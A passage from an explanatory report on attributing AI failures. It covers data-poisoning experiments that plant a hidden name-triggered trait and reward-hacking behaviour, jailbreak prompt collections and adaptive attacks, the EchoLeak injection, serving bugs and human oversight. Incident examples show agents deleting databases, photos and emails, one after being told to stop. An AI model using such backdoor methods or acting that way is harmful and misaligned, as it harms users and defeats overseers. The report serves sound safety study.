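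Even retraining can mislead if the developer tests a batch separately from the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe "poisoned" examples that have little effect until someone adds clean ones. In their main experiment, a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B had instructions to answer only in German, and wrote lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from such data if it has the same origin as the model that wrote them. Clarke and colleagues then trained the original model on different mixtures:

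| Training data | German answers to prompts that mention Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| Clean lists only | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The control prompts, which did not mention Michael, got no German answers. The longer training that comes with more data did not cause the German answers, since equally long training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. A search for similar text would not have helped either, because there was no German to find.

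The likely explanation is confounding. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so these lists alone don't show which of them goes with German. The model mostly associates German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leads the model to associate German with the name.

### Why scores for single examples miss joint effects

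Clarke and colleagues express this explanation as a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when someone mentions the name is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and perfectly matched tasks, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 3% by themselves and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

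The same formula gives the score that each example in the full mixture would get from an influence function:

| Group | Estimated effect of one example | Sum for the group | Effect of removing the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0.0035 points | 17 points | 76 points |
| 100,000 clean examples | 0.000009 points | 0.9 points | 73 points |

A clean example scores about 400 times lower than a poisoned one, so a ranking would put the clean examples at the bottom. Yet removing them all makes the trait almost disappear. Adding up the individual scores gives the wrong answer for both groups because each example's effect depends on how many of the others are present. MAGIC would have the same problem, since it also adds up individual influences to predict the effect of removing a group. Removing the clean examples would also mean removing 95% of the data, far more than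 in the tests where MAGIC was accurate.

Both groups also pass the but-for test. Their effects add up to 149 percentage points, although the trait appears in only 76% of cases, much as the three faults behind the hypothetical database wipe added up to more than the harm. It would be sensible for a developer to remove the poisoned examples and keep the clean ones, because the clean ones are useful even though they also contributed to the trait.

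Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If two documents are each enough to teach a model a false claim, removing only one has no effect, just as stopping only one of the two arsonists would not have saved the forest. Both documents therefore get a score near zero.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with a more worrying trait. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on graded tasks, paired with a prompt that asked for the cheating. Developers use such prompts so that a model will link the bad behaviour to the request and behave well otherwise. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate under that prompt was 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt showed almost no change.

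These experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, with data designed for the purpose, so the effect may be weaker or rarer in commercial training. The regression model is also incomplete, because very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data. But the results show that a developer should test a suspect batch by removing it from the full mixture, not by training on it alone. To find joint effects, the developer would also have to remove batches in combination. Ten data sources make 45 pairs, and retraining without each pair is feasible for a small fine-tuned model but not for a large one trained from scratch.

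Someone investigating such a model after release could easily blame the user. The model would fail in some people's sessions and not in others, and replaying a failed session with a different name would make the failure disappear. The investigator could correctly conclude from the replay that the name was a cause, but would need the training data to explain why it mattered.

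## When failures rise, have the users, the attackers, the model or the service changed?

A replay can explain one failed session, but companies often notice a problem because more sessions ended in harm this month than last month. The increase may have occurred because users are asking for riskier things, attackers have learned new tricks, the developer has released a weaker model, or engineers have changed the software that serves it.

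### Splitting a failure rate

Suppose a company sorts the requests it receives into kinds. Let p(x) be the share of requests of kind x, and r(x) the rate at which they fail. The overall failure rate is

R = Σ p(x) r(x).

R can rise because the mix of requests changes or because some kinds of request fail more often. Both happen in this invented example, where a hostile request counts as a failure if the attack succeeds.

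| | Share before | Failure rate before | Share after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 1% | 20% | 4% | 30% |
| Ordinary requests | 99% | 0.1% | 96% | 0.1% |
| All requests | 100% | 0.30% | 100% | 1.30% |

The overall rate rises by about 1.00 percentage point. To split the rise, one multiplies each change in share by the average failure rate, and each change in failure rate by the average share:

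change in mix: 0.03 × 0.25 − 0.03 × 0.001 ≈ 0.75 points

change in success rate: 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.25 points

The averages are needed because each change increases the effect of the other. If the mix had changed first, while attacks still succeeded 20% of the time, the mix would account for 0.60 points and the success rate for 0.40. If the success rate had changed first, the figures would be 0.90 and 0.10. Averaging the two orders gives 0.75 and 0.25, which are the Shapley values for two factors. Demographers have split differences between rates this way since Evelyn Kitagawa described the method in 1955.

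The split also depends on how well the company recognises hostile requests. Successful attacks are easier to spot because they leave damage behind. Suppose the company used to detect every successful attack but only half of the failed ones, and now detects every attack. The recorded success rate would fall from 33% to 30%, although the true rate had risen from 20% to 30%.

### Did the attackers improve, or did the model get worse?

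The 0.25 points come from a higher failure rate within hostile requests, but the model may not have changed, because the mix of tricks within that category can change. Suppose known tricks still succeed 20% of the time, while new tricks, which succeed 60% of the time, have grown from nothing to a quarter of hostile requests. The success rate then rises from 20% to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%, even though the model handles each trick exactly as before. An analyst who counted known and new tricks separately would attribute the whole rise to the change in mix.

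A better test is to cross requests with model versions. The company saves hostile requests from both periods and runs each set on both the old and the new model, with the same filters and tools. The success rates could follow any of these patterns:

| Explanation | Old requests, old model | Old requests, new model | New requests, old model | New requests, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers improved | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
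| The model got worse | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| The attackers exploit a weakness that came with the update | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| The model improved, but the attackers improved more | 20% | 10% | 45% | 30% |

A company can get only the first and last columns of figures from live traffic, and these are the same in every row. In the bottom row, a company that saw only the rise from 20% to 30% might withdraw the update, which would raise the attack success rate to 45%. About 300 requests in each of the four combinations would be enough to detect a difference between 20% and 30% fairly reliably.

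The third pattern may also arise because attackers refine their requests against whichever model is in service. Recent requests may not work on the old model only because nobody adapted them to it. The company could check this by giving testers equal time to attack each model. If the filters changed in the same period, it would also have to test all eight combinations of old and new requests, models and filters.

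### Methods for attributing a drop in performance

Statisticians have developed more general versions of this split, mainly for models that predict an outcome from structured data. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. With the graph, they can break the data down into mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

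P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)

Investigators then calculate a Shapley value for the change in each mechanism, which can be negative if that change partly offset the others. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes how investigators identify root causes from the order and size of these values. Like other Shapley values, they depend on which mechanisms the analyst chose to list.

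A small change in the data may reduce a model's accuracy more than a large one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore apply the same idea to the drop in performance. In one test, they removed many older patients from the data of hospitals in the American Midwest, trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths in intensive care, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. Training with more data on older patients then reduced the gap in performance between the regions by 36.6%.

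Zhang and colleagues rely on three assumptions:

- The investigator knows the causal graph and has data on every variable in it.
- The mechanisms change independently of one another.
- The new data contain no kind of case that was absent from the old data.

Data alone can't replace the causal graph, because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same drop in performance. Attackers can also violate all three assumptions. Their intentions are not in the logs, they change their behaviour in response to the model, and they invent requests that nobody has sent before. Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly leave adversarial changes out of their method.

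Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with unfamiliar cases by giving them a separate term. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and treat the cases it can't confidently place as common to both periods. The drop in performance then has three parts. Applied to a chatbot, these would be:

| Part of the drop | Meaning for a chatbot |
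|---|---|
| More of the hard cases that the model already met | Familiar but difficult requests have become more common |
| A changed relationship between cases and outcomes | The same kinds of request now fail more often |
| Poor results on cases that were rare or absent before | People are asking for new things |

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right 70% of the time there, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. The researchers had created this apparent change by leaving out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. A new model trained on West Virginian data that included education reached 70% in Maryland. Leaving out education, like lumping known and new tricks together,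 made a difference in the mix of cases look like a change in how each case turns out.

Averages can also hide a much larger decline in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for subgroups with an unacceptably large decline and then look for the variables that explain it. For a chatbot, the subgroup might be customers who write in one language or users of one product.

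### When people respond to the model

All these methods treat the mix of requests as something that changes independently of the model. Research on strategic classification drops that assumption. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which a designer publishes a rule and people then alter their own data if the benefit exceeds the cost. Someone with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise

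f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is the benefit from the rule's decision and c is the cost of the change.

Suppose a filter blocks any request with a risk score of 50 or more, and an attacker is willing to do enough work to lower a score by ten points. Any attack that originally scored below 60 will get through. The designer can anticipate this by blocking scores of 40 or more, but the filter will then also block honest requests that score between 40 and 49.

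In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the wider problem of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. They judge a model by its average loss on the data that arise once it is in use. They prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. The second condition may not hold for attackers, because closing one gap can send many of them to the next one at once.

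This affects how to interpret the 0.75 points. Hostile traffic may have grown from 1% to 4% because people heard that the new version was easy to trick. The update would then have contributed to both the change in mix and the higher success rate, and without it most of the rise might not have happened. The split describes how the failure rate rose, but not why people sent different requests.

A company could test whether an update attracted more hostile traffic by randomly assigning accounts to the old and new versions and comparing the hostile traffic from each group. If hostile traffic grows only among accounts with the new version, the update probably attracted it. The comparison may understate the effect, though, because people who hear that the new version is easy to trick will try the same tricks on the old one.

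Once a prompt that gets round a chatbot's restrictions is public, both the number of attacks and their success rate can rise without any attacker becoming more skilled. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 such prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts that had kept refining prompts over more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

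Defences also tend to look better before attackers have adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, re-examines 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rates rose because the original evaluations had used attacks designed for something else, not because the defences had deteriorated. The researchers had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so the 90% figure does not predict how often attacks would succeed in ordinary traffic.

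### User misconduct or model limit?

When a user tricks a model into doing what its developer forbids, there is a good case for attributing the result to the user. The user wanted the result, usually knew it was forbidden, and worked to get it. Without that effort, the harm would not have happened. If every successful attack counted as a defect in the model, a product's apparent quality would depend partly on how many determined people had tried to break it.

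Such a failure can be called a model limit because the safeguard did not serve its purpose. The developer trained the model to refuse because it expected some people to ask, and a refusal that stops only people who would have given up anyway prevents very little. If a published workaround succeeds on the first attempt for someone with no special skill, it is hard to call the attacker's ingenuity the main cause.

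A hostile request and a weak safeguard can both be causes of the same failure, because removing either one would have prevented it. The attacker may deserve nearly all the blame even when only the developer can fix the problem. An incident record should therefore have a separate field for each cause, and ideally a third for how much skill and time the attack took.

Calling the failure user misconduct is wrong in two common situations. Many attacks come from researchers testing a system so that its developer can repair it. Other attacks, such as the one made possible by the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, hide instructions in an email or web page, and the user is the victim.

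### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In mid-2023, many users complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. Peter Welinder, then the company's vice-president of product, denied it and suggested that the users had changed, because using the model more heavily had led them to notice problems they had missed before.

A few days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

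Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had confused behaviour with ability. The original prime test contained only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither could do the task, but the March version scored better on the original test because it usually answered "prime". In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These display well in a chat window but stop the text from running as a program, and the study had not checked whether the code inside them was correct.

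The study's later version used a balanced set of primes and composites and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. It attributed the fall partly to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. This is again a change in behaviour, although it made the answers worse.

The right repair depends on whether the model's formatting or its programming ability changed. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly had a real failure in June, caused by a change in the model. The company could fix it by removing the formatting marks, but that would not have helped if the model had lost its ability to program. The dispute didn't settle whether Welinder was right about users, because a fixed set of questions can't show changes on the users' side.

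### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has retrained it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified serious incidents at Microsoft by root cause. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, incorrect use by customers for 14.1% and operators' errors for 12.7%. These categories add up to 100% and none covers the model itself, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often the model was at fault. The study does show that poor output can come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, bugs or misuse, so poor output alone is weak evidence of any particular cause.

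In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models:

| Start | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Worse answers |
| 25 August | Servers using Google's TPU chips had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
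| Late August | A change to the code that chooses the next word exposed a compiler bug | The most probable word sometimes disappeared from the options |

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

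The formula for R, with x as the type of server, helps explain why the company was slow to find this. Suppose 5% of answers were bad on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers would rise only from 5% to 5.12%, which is easy to mistake for chance. With 16% misrouted, the rate would reach 7.4%.

The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

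Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three.

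The postmortem gives good evidence that the bugs were real, since engineers could describe how they worked and reproduce the compiler error. The evidence is weaker for its claim that users' problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". Engineers never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, although they reversed the change there as a precaution. The postmortem also doesn't match individual complaints to bugs, so it can't rule out that some users had become harder to please.

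Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company relied on evaluations but seemed to lack ordinary software tests. An evaluation measures the quality of the whole system's answers, while a test of the word-selection code could have found that fault directly.

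### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The same kind of dispute returned the following spring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company's explanation came after weeks of user backlash. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- **4 March to 7 April:** Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen.
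- **26 March to 10 April:** A change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- **16 to 20 April:** A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its messages short. In combination with other prompt changes, this made its code worse.

The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models directly, was unaffected. This helped to separate faults in the models from faults in the product built around them, much as running each set of requests on each model version separates changes in attackers from changes in models. Anthropic also intervened directly by removing lines from its system prompt and measuring the effect of each. One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The narrower set that the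 company ran before release had shown no problem.

Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from Anthropic's staff, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug probably also made customers reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text they would normally have kept in temporary storage. A customer could easily have mistaken this for heavier use of Claude.

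The lower default effort setting is harder to classify. Anthropic announced it in the program and let users choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. The weaker performance was arguably their choice, although people often accept defaults without considering the consequences, and Anthropic itself called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The company also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Deliberately lowering the effort setting is compatible with that statement because the model stayed the same, but a customer who got worse answers would have had little reason to care about the difference.

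### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers don't have to wait for a postmortem to learn that something has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. A customer collects answers from the provider and answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both could come from the same source. The best tests used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

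MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the provider, b and b′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k measures how similar two texts are. If the two sources are the same, answers are as similar across sources as within one, so the result is zero on average. Comparing whole samples also avoids mistaking the normal randomness of a model's answers for a change.

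With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A difference isn't necessarily a decline, because a provider may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or trained it further.

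A dishonest provider could try to pass such a test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising test prompts and answering them with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that addresses this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It ranks the provider's answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are identical, every rank should be equally likely.

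Outsiders have no trusted copy of closed models such as Claude and GPT, so they must compare new answers with ones they saved earlier. *You've Changed* (2025) has each model write 2,000 fictional reviews and compares their linguistic features. It also considers the case where the provider changes the model partway through, so the sample contains reviews from both versions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make monitoring cheap enough to repeat often. Frequent tests need a strict threshold, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

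These tests can show that a service's answers have changed, but not whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt or the hardware. Anthropic's bugs would also have been hard to detect this way. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor that sent 100 requests would have received less than one bad answer on average, and because routing was sticky, one account could have received many and another none. In 2026, a monitor connected to the API would have found nothing, because the faults were in Claude Code. To catch the deletion bug, an outsider would have had to run saved tasks through Claude Code, leave a session idle for more than an hour, and then resume it.

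## When is a missed error the overseer's failure?

When a model or service gets worse, an overseer can still prevent harm by catching its errors in time. Even if a replay shows that rejecting a request would have prevented the harm, missing the error is the overseer's failure only if a reasonable person in the same position would have rejected the request.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions:

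- **Causal power:** the person can really change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can stay attentive, make a decision and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Time is not on the list, but too little of it can remove the first two items, since someone with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it or may not reach the button. The table gives an example of each kind of gap. The first three come from the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted, the fourth is a hypothetical case from Sterz and colleagues, and the last comes from Hoffmann.

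| Missing | Example |
|---|---|
| Information | A user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. |
| Time | A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. |
| Power | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting a user's emails after repeated commands to stop. More than 200 had gone by the time the user reached a computer and ended the program. |
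| Ability | Someone watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. |
| Motive | Doctors rely on an opioid risk score because they fear losing their licences if they appear to over-prescribe. |

The OpenClaw user noticed the problem and tried to stop it, so closer attention at that point would not have helped. When a condition is missing by design, the failure is in the arrangement rather than the person. Sterz and colleagues connect this to blame because their first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a company can't give a reviewer a "reject" button that does nothing and then hold the reviewer responsible for the result. They also allow for shared responsibility, so a company that meets the conditions isn't excused just because the overseer meets them too.

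Sterz and colleagues count a person under the influence of drugs as lacking self-control. Taken literally, this would excuse a supervisor who got drunk on duty, though most people would blame the supervisor for drinking. An investigator therefore has to ask whether a condition such as self-control was missing and, if so, who removed it.

Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. People can feel powerless without being so, but an overseer who believes their decision makes no difference has little reason to prepare for it.

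### How good performance weakens supervision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Automation complacency combines too much trust in a system with a tendency to stop monitoring it, so a complacent reviewer may not look at the output at all.

Anthropic measured the effect in coding with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment where an agent asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

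These rates may not apply to developers protecting their own work, since the testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the study to support its product's change from manual approval to an automated check. The decline within sessions fits the idea that approval becomes a habit. It would be stronger evidence if the timing of the dangerous command had been randomized for each tester, because otherwise the testers who clicked fastest may be over-represented among those who had already handled 50 requests.

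Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, which can arrive by the dozen, but they reject 39% of its plans, which each set out a whole approach. Some users probably reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is reliable, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The incentive to check less can be strong. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, that checking an action takes 20 seconds, and that a careful check catches half of the harmful ones. The user then spends about 11 hours on checks for each error caught. If a better model makes one harmful error in 10,000 actions, the figure rises to about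 111 hours.

Now suppose that the user responds by checking less, and catches only 5% of errors:

| | Harmful actions per 10,000 | Share caught | Harm per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful user | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better model, relaxed user | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Faulty update, relaxed user | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |

In the second row, the user has become a much worse overseer, yet there is less harm than before. In the third row, an update brings back the old error rate, and harm rises tenfold, to almost twice its original level. A company comparing the last two rows would blame the update, which did cause the rise. But the same error rate did only about half as much harm in the first row, when the user was still checking carefully.

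Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

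That is plausible, but not all interruptions are supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Interrupting also works only if harm develops slowly. A user who watches for trouble may be able to stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but not one that deletes a database in nine seconds.

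Users can adapt to a system months before that adaptation leads to a failure. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had regularly used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, and had posted videos praising it. On the driver's last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes. The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings, and the car drove under a tractor-trailer. Someone who reviewed only that trip would see an inattentive driver and miss the user adaptation that the system's good performance had encouraged over the preceding months.

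### Planting errors to measure what care would achieve

To find out whether a particular reviewer fell short, one needs to know what careful people would have caught in the same position. A company can measure this with planted errors:

1. Insert realistic errors with known answers into ordinary work, in a way that makes approving them harmless.
2. Record how many the actual reviewer catches.
3. Give the same work to peers with the same training, screen and time, and ask them to pay full attention.
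4. Repeat the test with more time or better information.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Who reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| The actual reviewer | 18% | 82% |
| Attentive peers, same screen and time | 30% | 70% |
| Attentive peers, more time and a clear summary of each command's effects | 80% | 20% |

The reviewer did worse than the peers, but even perfect diligence would have missed most of the errors. If the peers catch everything that the reviewer catches, the formula for the probability of necessity gives the share of the reviewer's misses that diligence would have prevented:

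(0.82 − 0.70) / 0.82 ≈ 15%

If the peers overlook some errors that the reviewer catches, the share could be higher, up to 0.30 / 0.82 ≈ 37%. Attentive people with more time and a better screen would have prevented at least 76% of the misses. Although the reviewer could have done somewhat better, the company that designed the screen could have done much more to prevent the misses.

A reviewer who approved everything unread would miss every error, and diligent review would have prevented 30% of those misses. The figure was 90% in the earlier example of the wiped database, on the assumption that a reviewer who looks will nearly always catch the error.

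The planted errors should resemble the one under investigation, because catch rates can vary widely between kinds of error. Peers might catch 90% of the commands that openly name the production database but only 5% of those that reach it through a script. The test also needs enough attempts, since a catch rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 20 attempts and about 5 with 300.

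Frequent planted errors would make reviewers more alert than usual, which is a good reason to plant only one per session, as Anthropic did. The peers should also handle as many routine requests before the error as the reviewer had. Otherwise they will be less tired than the reviewer was, and the company may blame the reviewer for fatigue that its own schedule caused.

Testing attentive peers shows what the overseer could have done. Testing ordinary reviewers is also useful, because it shows what the company should have expected. Anthropic's testers were ordinary reviewers, so we can't infer from their 13.6% how many of the dangerous commands a careful developer would have caught.

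### Hindsight

Without such a test, investigators have to judge what a reviewer should have noticed when they already know the outcome. This makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred considered it more likely, on the same facts, than those who were not.

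An investigator who knows the outcome can easily overestimate how noticeable an error was to the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approved 400 commands in a day and the 312th deleted a database. The danger is obvious to an investigator who opens the log at that line, but the reviewer saw the command between two harmless ones, with no sign that it deserved more attention. The investigator may also read warnings into earlier messages that looked routine at the time.

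Planted errors largely avoid hindsight bias, because the peers don't know which request contains the error. When a company has only one real failure to judge, it can mix the request that led to the failure with harmless ones and show them all to people who haven't heard about the incident. Telling experts to ignore the outcome is a weaker safeguard, since they can't forget it.

### The death in Tempe

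On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States but does not assign blame or legal liability. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because they were distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip.

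The NTSB also listed five contributing factors. Three concerned Uber's self-driving unit, which assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against their complacency. The other two were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The evidence against the operator is strong. The operator's video-streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The operator told investigators that the tablet controlling the driving system had needed attention, but its records show no interaction at that time.

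The NTSB analyzed sight lines and found that there was a clear view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 0.7 g, needs about 200 feet to stop. An attentive operator would therefore have had about two seconds to notice her and still stop in time. In a test four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, but that distance is probably too generous because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look. Even with some allowance for hindsight, the two-second margin supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

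The evidence against Uber's arrangement is also strong. The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each switch it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. By the end of the delay a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard when braking could only soften the impact.

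Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

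The operator had the training, view, time and brake pedal needed to intervene, but was not paying attention. Both the operator and Uber contributed to that. The operator chose to stream a show. Uber had assigned the operator to work alone on a route the operator had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode, and it did not properly use its tools for monitoring operators. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

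As far as the simulations can show, the crash would not have happened if the operator had been attentive or if the brakes had not been disabled. Calling the operator's inattention the "probable cause" and the weaknesses in Uber's safety management "contributing" is therefore a judgement about importance, not a measurement of how much each mattered.

### The language test

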